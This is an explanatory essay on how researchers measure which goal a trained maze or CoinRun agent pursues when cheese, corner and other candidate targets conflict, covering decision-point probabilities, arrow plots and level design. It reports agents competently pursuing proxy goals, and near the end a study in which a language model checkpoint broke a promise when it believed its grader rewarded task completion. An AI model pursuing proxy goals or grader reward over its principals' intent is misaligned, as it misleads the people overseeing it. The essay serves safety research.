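# Measuring which goal a navigation policy pursues when targets conflict

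## The problem: one trained behaviour, several possible goals

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained machine learning system stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Much of the experimental work on it uses a simple simulated game in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Mazes suit this work because the experimenter can move the cheese, hide it or add a rival object, and then see whether the mouse's route changes.

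The mouse learns by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number the designer has attached to certain events. Training makes the actions that led to reward more probable. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability based on what the agent currently observes. In the maze studies, the policy is a neural network that takes a picture of the whole maze as input and outputs probabilities for five actions: moving in each of the four directions and standing still.

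A level is one maze with its walls, start square and targets. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the agent reaches a target or runs out of time. The trajectory is the sequence of positions and actions in an episode. An agent that saw the same level repeatedly could memorize the moves, so researchers use procedural generation, in which a program builds many different levels from random numbers. The agent can then earn reward consistently only if it learns to solve mazes in general.

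### Cheese in the corner

The standard case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues changed the maze game from Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade-style games, so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. They trained an agent on this version, then ran it in the original game, where the cheese can lie anywhere. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. It could still solve mazes, including ones it had never seen. They report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the network's initial weights.

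Training reward could not have determined which goal the policy learned. Suppose one policy heads for the cheese wherever it is, and another always heads for the corner. On a level with the cheese in the corner, both take the same steps and collect the same reward, so the reward favours neither policy. Training on more levels of the same kind would not change that.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few exceptional levels may not be enough either. Suppose the total reward for an episode runs from 0 to 1, and heading for the corner loses reward on a share α of the training levels. A corner-seeking policy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and is optimal on the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it can stop at any policy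 within ε of the best average, it can stop at the corner-seeking policy whenever α is no larger than ε. With one exceptional level in a thousand, for example, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. The theorem shows only that training can end this way, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

The inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others when the data allow several, determines which goal the policy learns. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, suggests that the policy learns "go to the top right" because moving up and to the right is a simple pattern of action. The cheese and the corner may not be the only candidate goals. The cheese is also yellow, so the policy could be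 pursuing its colour. In a companion experiment with coloured objects, agents mostly followed a target's colour and disregarded its shape.

One might object that the experiment is unfair because no learner could work out from such training that the cheese was what counted. Koch and colleagues accept this premise and reply that this is the problem, because richer environments are also likely to contain proxies that match the reward throughout training and diverge from it later. Their reply seems right only if "failure" means not doing what the designer intended, since the agent made no error about the data it had.

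### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

The 2021 paper called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure". The 2022 version adopted the current name, "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed. Langosco and colleagues define it as a failure in which an agent earns low reward in conditions unlike those of training because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The intended goal is the one the designer's reward was meant to teach, here reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same reward in training, such as reaching the corner. The paper also gives a formal definition, based on whether a goal-directed policy or an undirected one better explains the agent's trajectories.

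In a capability failure, the more familiar kind, the agent can no longer navigate competently. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. Such failures can cause only accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm, which is why the distinction matters to people who work on AI safety.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) offer a second definition, which covers any learning system and adds a condition. The behaviour in the new setting must be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal, and the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in that setting. They count a system as capable of a task if it needs little further tuning to perform the task well, relative to learning it from scratch. They call this definition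 of capability provisional.

The extra condition matters in the maze. A network trained with the cheese always on one corner square could fail to learn to detect cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, it would still walk efficiently to the corner and earn little reward, so it would fit the definition in Langosco and colleagues. Under the definition in Shah and colleagues, this would be a capability failure if brief retraining could not get the network to the cheese. Watching it walk to the corner would not show whether retraining could do so.

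Both definitions draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which holds that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. Neither requires the network to contain a representation of its goal. Koch and colleagues use the intentional stance to avoid attributing goals to an agent that acts at random, and to exclude the empty "goal" of doing whatever the policy happens to do.

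*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, and that in realistic settings a wrong goal may itself lead to incompetent behaviour. Some maze agents, for example, end up at neither the cheese nor the corner, which an observer could interpret as a third goal or as incompetence. The most recent maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), keeps the usual definition but treats it as part of the wider problem of predicting, from an agent's training history, which goals it will pursue in new environments.

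### The first results in CoinRun

The best-known demonstration in the 2022 paper uses another Procgen game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a two-dimensional level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, beside a wall. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally went past it and continued competently to the end of the level.

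An agent that runs the length of a level will touch many coins by accident, so counting coins is a poor way to tell what it pursues. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), whose paper *CoinRun* presents a company's own remedy for the problem, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

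Shah and colleagues checked the same point by making the coin invisible, which left the agent's reward nearly unchanged. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents, however, missed it less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. These agents may therefore have kept a weak tendency to move towards the coin.

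The same team then trained agents on mixtures of levels, with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of them. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it missed the coin and reached the end. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more random placement reduced it further. Training evidently responded to even a small difference in reward. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about half the time, as the crude script did, then ignoring it on 2% of levels lowers the average reward by only about 1%.

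Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, placing it uniformly at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level. The researchers used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so the benefit of varying the coin's position does not depend on one training setup.

The CoinRun agent's proxy goal could have been "move right" or "reach the wall", since the two coincide in ordinary levels. Koch and colleagues separated them with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also estimates future reward to guide training. That estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The agent's movement thus fitted "move right", while the reward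 estimate fitted "reach the wall".

### Widening the cheese region

Varying the cheese's position during training helped more gradually in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly in an upper-right region, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions earned more reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. However, agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

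A likely reason is that a larger region changes the proxy goal without removing it. Once the cheese can be on any of several squares, walking to the corner no longer earns the reward every time, and the agent has to find the cheese nearby. But the rule "go to the upper right, then take the cheese" still succeeds on every training level, because the cheese never appears on the far side of the maze. This cannot be the full explanation, since coins confined to the last fifth of a CoinRun level were enough in Shah and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different games, algorithms and networks, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause.

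These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere, because the experimenters built the training levels to make the goals coincide. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* similarly criticizes the gap between training and test conditions in the 2022 paper.

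### The network that later studies examined most

Most of the later attention has gone to one agent from the series, which Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines this agent's network, which has 3.5 million trained parameters and 15 convolutional layers, a type suited to images. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The full game grid is 25×25 squares, so the cheese region covers 4% of the largest mazes and a bigger share of smaller ones. The network has no memory, so its action probabilities depend only on the current picture of the maze.

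Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the 5×5 region and the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. This network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "ignores the cheese" describes it poorly. The networks trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions, however, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

A figure like 71.4% shows where episodes ended, but not how strongly the policy favoured the cheese when it had to choose a direction. Researchers therefore use two kinds of measure. A decision-point measure is the probability the policy gives to each route at the square where the shortest routes to the two targets diverge. A whole-trajectory measure uses the full episode, for instance which target the agent reached or how likely its path would be under each goal.

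## Building tests in which the candidate goals come apart

Both kinds of measure require mazes in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Before running any agent, the experimenter lists the goals that would have earned the training reward, works out what an agent pursuing each one would do on a given level, and keeps the levels where the behaviours differ.

### A worked example

Suppose that in every training maze the cheese is in the top right corner, and that corner is the only open square in the right-hand column. At least three goals then fit the training reward equally well: reaching the cheese, reaching the corner square, and going as far right as the walls allow. The table shows how an agent with each goal should behave in three altered mazes.

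| Goal pursued | Cheese moved to lower left | Cheese removed | Cheese moved to lower left and end wall opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Goes to lower left | No definite prediction | Goes to lower left |
| Corner | Goes to corner | Goes to corner | Goes to corner and stays |
| Move right | Goes to corner | Goes to corner | Passes the corner and keeps going right |

Moving the cheese separates "cheese" from the other two goals, but not "corner" from "move right". If the cheese is removed instead, a single walk to the corner is compatible with all three goals, because an agent that seeks only cheese has no reason to prefer any route. But if the agent goes straight to the corner in maze after maze, something other than the cheese must be guiding it.

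Opening the end wall separates all three goals, provided the cheese is not in the corner. Otherwise, the episode would end when the agent reached the corner, before it could go any further. An open wall is also new to the network and might disrupt its behavior, so the simpler test with the wall closed is worth running too.

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind in CoinRun by making the end wall passable. A wall-seeking agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but theirs carried on through it all 114 times. If the agent had a 2.6% chance of stopping each time, independently of the other times, there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing no stops. The result therefore rules out "reach the wall" as a description of the policy's usual behaviour. It does not explain why the agent moves right, since a mere habit of pressing right would produce the same result.

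### What more mazes can and cannot settle

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons this can fail.

Representational unidentifiability arises mainly because the same preferences can be described by many different sets of numbers. If every other square is worth 0, the same routes are optimal whether the cheese is worth 10 or 1. Amin and Singh prove that a reward function R and any function αR + c, with α positive and c constant, lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment built on the same squares. The proof assumes that the agent collects reward indefinitely. In a game that ends at the cheese, a bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to delay. Amin and Singh also include in this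 category the function that rewards every square equally, which no observation can exclude because it makes all behaviour optimal. Testing the agent in more mazes cannot remove any of this uncertainty, but it is harmless for rescaled rewards because the agent would act identically everywhere.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some maze, but not in the mazes the observer has used. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen its path. A maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives the observer some idea of how the two rewards compare.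 The cheese in the corner is a problem of the same kind, so new mazes can solve it.

Amin and Singh also provide a rule for choosing mazes when observations are hard to obtain. The observer keeps track of every reward function that fits the behaviour so far, then picks the maze guaranteed to shrink that set most, whichever remaining function is the true one. They simulated agents on 10×10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best method restricted to a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square it estimated worst.

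Their method assumes that the agent behaves optimally, so a single suboptimal step could rule out the true reward function. Trained networks do take such steps, which is a good reason to test them on many levels and report how often they reach each target.

### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally define which levels can distinguish an intended goal from a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the maximum intended reward. When C is 0, every level is either non-distinguishing or C-distinguishing.

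This definition is meant for training. It identifies the levels on which the intended reward can penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy, and not all of these make good tests. For example, if walls seal off the corner of a maze but not the cheese, no policy can reach the corner. All policies then pursue it equally well, including those that ignore the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. But nobody can predict what a corner-seeking agent would do there.

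A maze in which the only way to the corner runs through the cheese has a similar defect. Taking the cheese ends the episode, so the corner is again unreachable and the level counts as distinguishing the two goals. But an agent walking towards the corner would collect the cheese on the way and appear to have been pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues excluded comparable cases, where the route to one object ran through the other, from their test with coloured objects.

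If walls seal off the cheese, every policy gets no reward, so the level is non-distinguishing however far the cheese is from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues place walls at random, with a 25% chance for each square. About 7% of their levels are unsolvable when the cheese is placed randomly, and about 18% when it is in the corner. They kept these levels in the test set, so even a perfect agent would miss some of the reward, and they use agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the realistic ceiling. For a study of which goal an agent pursues, it is simpler to discard every level where the agent cannot reach both targets independently.

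### How many distinguishing levels training needs

The same team trained agents in three games on 13×13 grids. In the first, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the proxy is a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and may learn to hoard keys. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in the keys game, and each test used 256 distinguishing levels.

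The standard training method in the comparison was domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed mix. The alternatives favour levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less reward than it could. Robust prioritized level replay stores these levels and trains on them again, and ACCEL also edits them to produce similar ones. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward on a level. The researchers used either the highest reward the agent had earned there or the true maximum, which they computed by solving the maze.

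With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. Below those shares, they earned little reward under the true goal on the test levels but scored highly when the researchers counted visits to the corner or the dish instead. They also did well on non-distinguishing levels, so poor navigation does not explain the low reward.

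The regret-based methods mostly needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the computed maximum worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With the cruder estimate, it did worse than domain randomization in the keys game, where an agent is unlikely to find a high reward by chance and the maximum reward is therefore underestimated.

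The 10% threshold is well above the 2% that greatly reduced misgeneralization in CoinRun, so a share that works in one game may be too low in another. Longer training was not much of a substitute for a higher share of distinguishing levels. In the dish game, domain randomization with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

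Because the policy sees the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. This theoretical guarantee assumes that the search can find the worst levels. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods failed unless the researchers let ACCEL's edits create some, for example by moving the cheese.

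Searching for levels with low reward instead of high regret does not work, because a low score may only mean that the maze is impossible. When the team tried it in the corner game, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels under most training mixes. The same problem arises when searching for test levels that reveal which goal a policy pursues.

In one test worth copying, they fixed the walls and the start square, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and recorded the average reward for each. Because only the cheese moved, the resulting map showed where each policy failed, including "blind spots" in some policies that otherwise reached the cheese reliably. The map covers one maze and one training run per method, so it is better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are.

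### How long a goal can stay hidden

Two goals can require routes that separate only near the end. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014), a paper in automated planning, studies how to arrange an environment so that an agent's actions reveal its goal as early as possible. It introduces a measure of this overlap called worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear.

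*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) expresses worst-case distinctiveness in terms of plans. Let Π′ be the set of optimal plans for one goal and Π″ the set for another. The worst-case distinctiveness of the pair is the length of the longest action sequence that begins both a plan in Π′ and a plan in Π″. With more than two goals, it is the largest value over all pairs.

In the small maze below, S is the start, J a junction, K the corner, C the cheese and # a wall.

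```
# # # K
# # # .
S . . J
. # # .
. . . C
```

The only shortest route to the corner is right, right, right, up, up. The cheese is also five moves away, and there are two shortest routes to it: right three times and then down twice, or down twice and then right three times. A shortest route to the corner and one to the cheese can share at most their first three moves, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. An agent seeking the cheese might reveal its goal on the first move by going down, but it might also go right first.

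If we add a wall in the square below J, the only route to the cheese starts downwards and the only route to the corner starts to the right, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. *Goal Recognition Design* presents a method that automates this kind of change by calculating which actions to remove from the agent's options.

Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves no loops, so each target has a single shortest route. The worst-case distinctiveness for the cheese and the corner is therefore the number of steps from the start to the decision point. Mazes made by scattering walls at random can have several equally short routes, so there may be several places where an agent might commit to one target.

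Steps taken before the routes to the two goals diverge don't show which goal the policy is pursuing. *WoRD* (2026), which presents a method for inferring an agent's destination while it is still moving, therefore requires the estimate to keep several goals as candidates for as long as the path fits them all. A maze tester can shorten the shared stretch by moving the start square or the walls. The shortest possible stretch isn't always best, because a policy's habitual first move would then look like a choice of target.

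The original measure assumes optimal agents. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) adapts it to imperfect agents by working out the path a particular agent would take to each goal and counting the opening actions that all the paths share. The agent model can be a neural network. This method is awkward to apply to a maze policy because a tester can't instruct the policy to pursue the corner in one run and the cheese in another. The tester would have to train a separate reference agent for each goal or fall back on shortest paths.

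### Agents that reach neither target

When a test has two targets, the agent may reach neither, and those episodes need their own count. Suppose that in 100 episodes an agent reaches the cheese 40 times and the corner 20 times, and runs out of time in the other 40. An experimenter who counts only cheese would report 60 failures, which readers might take for 60 cases of goal misgeneralization. An experimenter who drops the unfinished episodes would report a two-to-one preference for cheese. Neither figure shows that the agent reached no target in 40 of the episodes.

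In one CoinRun level shown by Armstrong and colleagues, the ordinary agent stayed on the left, short of some monsters, and reached neither the coin nor the far end. They think it was trying to get round the monsters and continue right, but it might equally have been a capability failure. If many runs reach neither target, the experimenter should revisit the list of candidate goals and check whether the agent can still navigate.

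That check is most useful on the test levels. Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures in CoinRun on levels like the training levels, and goal misgeneralization on levels where the coin had been moved. Their capability figures therefore do not measure how often moving the coin itself caused agents to die or get stuck.

In some games, an agent can satisfy both goals in one episode. In the corner game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, only the cheese ends the episode, so an agent can visit the corner and then collect the cheese. Recording which target the agent reached first avoids counting such an episode twice.

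### The same method applied to beliefs

Conflict tests can also separate goals that are not places. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do what users and developers want or what they believe their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, will reward. The two usually coincide in ordinary training. Teaching a model that the grader likes a certain coding style does not separate them, because the model may infer that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature and another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two copies produced the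 feature. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test in which a model had to break a promise to finish a task. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The team also tried the method on models they had trained to please one known party. Documents about a single party's preferences did not reveal which party it was, but documents with opposed preferences identified it correctly on a set of short Python tasks.

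## Measuring the choice at the decision point

Because Procgen's mazes have no loops, the decision point, which Mini and colleagues call the "decision square", is easy to find. For each level, the experimenter does the following:

1. Find the path from the start to the cheese and the path from the start to the corner.
2. Compare the two paths square by square. The last square they share is the decision point.
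3. Note the next move on each path. These are the cheese-ward and corner-ward actions.
4. Put the mouse on the decision point, run the policy once on the resulting picture, and record the probability of every action.

In the maze below, S is the start, K the corner, C the cheese and # a wall.

```
# # # K
# # # .
S . D .
# # . #
# # C #
```

The path to the corner is right, right, right, up, up. The path to the cheese is right, right, down, down. They share their first two moves, so the decision point is D, where the policy can go down toward the cheese or right toward the corner. The two paths cannot meet again after D, because that would create a loop.

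If one target lies on the path to the other, the level has no decision point and cannot be used here. Mini and colleagues left out levels with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, partly because the cheese in those levels would probably be only a few steps from the fork.

The experimenter should also define the corner as the top-right open square, which has to be found separately for each level. When a maze is smaller than the full grid, walls fill the remaining space, so the top-right square of the grid may not be part of the maze.

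### Reading the action probabilities

Suppose that at D the policy gives probability 0.55 to the cheese-ward action and 0.35 to the corner-ward action. The other 0.10 covers going back, pushing against the wall and standing still. The cheese share is the cheese-ward probability divided by the sum of the two target-ward probabilities:

cheese share = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.35) ≈ 0.61

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

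log-odds = ln(0.55 / 0.35) ≈ 0.45

A share of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and negative log-odds mean that the policy favours the corner. The share is easier to interpret, but the log-odds are better for comparing changes when the policy is already close to certain, because the probabilities can then change only slightly. A rise in the share from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. But when one of the probabilities is almost zero, a trivial change in it can change the log-odds a lot.

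Neither number includes the remaining probability, which needs reporting separately. A policy that gave 0.055 to the cheese, 0.035 to the corner and 0.91 to standing still would have the same share and log-odds as the policy above but would hardly move.

The experimenter also has to add up the probabilities of all the outputs that produce the same action, because the maze network has 15 outputs for only five distinct actions. Langosco and colleagues used one architecture for all their games, which is why there are extra outputs. Mini and colleagues explain in a footnote that two of the moves have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs all mean standing still.

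This also affects the cheese share of a network with no preference. If all 15 outputs were equally likely, a move with three outputs would have probability 0.20 and a move with one output about 0.07. If the first move led to the cheese and the second to the corner, the cheese share would be 0.75, even though the network had learned nothing. Training can easily override this imbalance, but it is a good reason to vary which direction leads to which target.

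### From the probabilities to the branch taken

The cheese share also predicts which branch the agent will take, under certain conditions. Suppose the policy has no memory and the agent always returns to the decision point after a stray move, meaning any action that leads into neither branch. On each return, the policy receives the same picture and gives the same probabilities. The chance of entering the cheese branch first is therefore

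0.55 + 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.10² × 0.55 + … = 0.55 / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.61

which is the cheese share. Standing still and pushing against a wall satisfy the condition automatically, because the mouse stays where it is. A step back does not, and neither does a step into a side passage at a four-way junction.

If the agent returned after only half of its stray moves, it would enter the cheese branch in about 58% of episodes, the corner branch in 37% and neither in 5%. The cheese share would still be correct for the episodes in which the agent entered a branch, but no longer for all episodes.

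The prediction also assumes that the agent has enough time and doesn't turn back after entering a branch. Researchers also measure capture rates because an agent can enter the right branch without ever reaching the target. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same 5×5 network, reports that the mouse very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze, so the assumption is probably close to true for this network.

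### Sampled and most probable actions

A program can choose actions from a policy's probabilities by sampling, so that an action with probability 0.55 occurs 55% of the time, or by always taking the most probable action. In the worked example, an agent that sampled would take the cheese branch about 61% of the time, and an agent that always took the most probable action would take it every time. The second agent would do the same if the probability of moving toward the cheese were 0.99. An experimenter who records only the most probable action therefore cannot tell a slight preference from a strong one.

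Always taking the most probable action can also trap an agent without memory. If the most probable action is right at one square and left at the next, the agent will go back and forth until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions will eventually leave the loop.

Sampling adds noise, however. The 71.4% capture figure for the 5×5 network comes from one sampled run on each level. That is enough for an average over 5,239 levels, but it reveals little about the policy's preference on any particular level. Evaluating the policy once at the decision point gives its exact action probabilities there.

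The measure also helps when the experimenter changes the length of a route. In *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* (2023), Peli Grietzer, a member of the team that studied the network, describes editing mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The team measured the probability of a first move towards the cheese rather than how often the agent reached it. A longer walk gives a sampling agent more chances to leave the route, so it could reach the cheese less often even if its choice at the fork stayed the same.

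For the large statistical analysis, however, the team used captures as the outcome. Peli Grietzer suspects that the network's action scores around the decision point would have shown one of the weaker effects more clearly, but says collecting them would have taken a lot of extra work.

### A before-and-after comparison in 100 mazes

Mini and colleagues used the decision-point measure to test whether an edit to the network's internal activity, known as a steering vector, made the policy less likely to seek cheese. For each of 100 mazes, they recorded the probability of the action leading toward the cheese at the decision point, with both the original and the edited network. They plotted one value per maze for each version, so a value of 0.75 under "original" means that the unedited policy gave that action a probability of 0.75 in one maze.

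The median probability fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Each maze was compared with itself, so differences in layout between mazes cannot explain the fall.

The edit probably did not simply damage the policy, because most of the lost cheese-ward probability went to the other target. The corner-ward probability rose substantially, while the total for all other actions hardly changed. The fall in the cheese-ward probability alone would not have ruled out damage. As a control, Mini and colleagues added random numbers of similar size to the same part of the network, which left the policy somewhat incoherent.

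Applying the edit in the opposite direction did not make the action toward the cheese more probable. The median probability was already 0.81, so many mazes had little room for an increase, and log-odds would have been a fairer scale for those. This ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would not have prevented a rise in mazes where the original probability was low.

Plotting every maze is good practice even without an edit. A policy with a cheese share of 0.98 in half the mazes and 0.02 in the other half makes a firm choice that depends on the maze. Its average is 0.50, the same as for a policy with a share of 0.50 everywhere, which has no preference in any maze.

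### Arrow plots of the whole maze

The same reading is possible at every open square. Mini and colleagues moved the mouse to each one in turn, ran the policy and drew an arrow with these horizontal and vertical components:

x = P(right) − P(left)

y = P(up) − P(down)

Suppose the probabilities at D are 0.35 for right, 0.04 for left, 0.01 for up, 0.55 for down and 0.05 for standing still. The arrow then has x = 0.31 and y = −0.54, so it points down and to the right, straight at a wall. The mouse cannot move diagonally, so the arrow shows the balance of the probabilities rather than a move the mouse would make.

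A plot of these arrows shows where the agent would tend to go from anywhere in the maze. In one example, the arrows on squares near the cheese led to it, while the others led along a path towards the top right that stopped short of the corner. In another, the arrows led from a square only three steps north of the cheese away to the corner. The team chose many of its published examples because they were interesting, and warns that they give a slanted view of the network, which often does reach the cheese.

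Peli Grietzer points out that the decision point alone cannot show whether the agent keeps the same goal throughout a maze. An agent might favour the cheese at the fork and then the corner two squares further on. In an arrow plot, some arrows inside the cheese branch would then point back towards the fork. He weakly suspects that this network's priorities depend on where the mouse is.

The plots can also reveal a destination the experimenter did not list. In some mazes, the agent settled away from both targets. The team at first dismissed these mazes as exceptions, but later concluded that the agent's goals were richer than the two they had expected. A cheese share would not have revealed this, because it counts every step toward the corner as a choice of the corner, wherever the agent ends up.

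Arrows lose information because they reduce five probabilities to two numbers. An arrow of zero length may mean that the agent stands still, or that left and right are equally likely. If the cheese is to the left of a junction and the corner is to the right, a balanced choice therefore produces no arrow, so the plots are better for finding patterns than for measuring the choice at the junction. Drawing a separate arrow for each direction avoids the problem but makes the plot more crowded.

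Averaging over all squares is also a poor substitute for measuring at the fork, because most squares in a maze are in corridors with one obvious way forward, and including them dilutes a large change at the fork. Mini and colleagues overwrote eleven of the network's internal signals with values recorded in a different maze. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place. In a similar comparison at the decision points of 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

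### Loops, several forks and open spaces

In a maze with loops, there may be several shortest routes to a target and no single last square shared by the routes to the cheese and the corner. The experimenter can instead classify each action by whether it shortens the walk to the cheese only, the corner only, both or neither. A square counts as a decision point if it has at least one cheese-only action and one corner-only action.

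In the looped maze from the previous section, junction J qualifies under this rule because going down leads only towards the cheese and going up only towards the corner. But an agent can commit to the cheese earlier, by going down at the start, and then it never reaches J. Measuring only at J would leave out those runs and underestimate how often the policy pursues the cheese.

More than two targets are easy to handle if all the routes part at one square. The experimenter divides the probability of moving toward each target by the sum of these probabilities. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a maze of this kind. The agent had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, and then a gem. The test maze was a cross with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could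 collect any object first. It took the blue key 93% of the time. The study counted which object the agent collected instead of reading its action probabilities, but in a maze with one junction the two measures should agree closely unless the agent often turns back.

If three targets separate at two successive forks, the shares multiply. For example, if a memoryless policy has a share of 0.6 for the branch containing B and C, and then a share of 0.7 for B over C, its chance of heading for B is 0.42, provided it doesn't turn back.

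In an open room, moving up and moving right may both bring the agent closer to both targets for many steps. In that case, the routes to the two targets separate gradually, and the agent doesn't choose between them at any single square. The experimenter has to use the whole path to measure the choice.

### Placing the agent at the fork

In a maze without loops, moving the mouse to the decision point is a fairly mild intervention, because every route from the start to either target passes through that square. But if the agent often gets stuck before then, the measurement describes a choice it seldom makes, so it helps to record how many ordinary runs reach the decision point. Arrow plots are more prone to this problem because they include dead ends that the agent may never enter.

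Even a fork that the agent reaches by itself may differ from those it met in training. Peli Grietzer notes that in almost every possible training maze for the 5×5 network, the decision point was inside the top-right region, so a fork near the bottom left is new to the network. Such forks are still valid test cases, since the test is meant to find out what the policy does in new situations, but the difference is a reason to sample forks from all over the maze.

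The experimenter must also make the rest of the game consistent with the new position. In the key-collecting game, for example, an agent placed beyond a locked door should already have used the key.

If a policy has memory, its action probabilities depend on earlier observations as well as the current one, so an agent placed at the fork with an empty memory may choose differently from one that has walked there. One solution is to force the agent along the path from the start, updating its memory at each step, and read the probabilities when it reaches the fork. Another is to let it walk freely and read them when it first arrives, although this leaves out the runs that never get there.

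### When the probabilities are unavailable

When an experimenter can watch an agent but cannot read its action probabilities, they must estimate the cheese share from repeated runs by counting which branch the agent enters first. Stray moves at the fork don't affect this count, but runs in which the agent enters neither branch must be counted separately.

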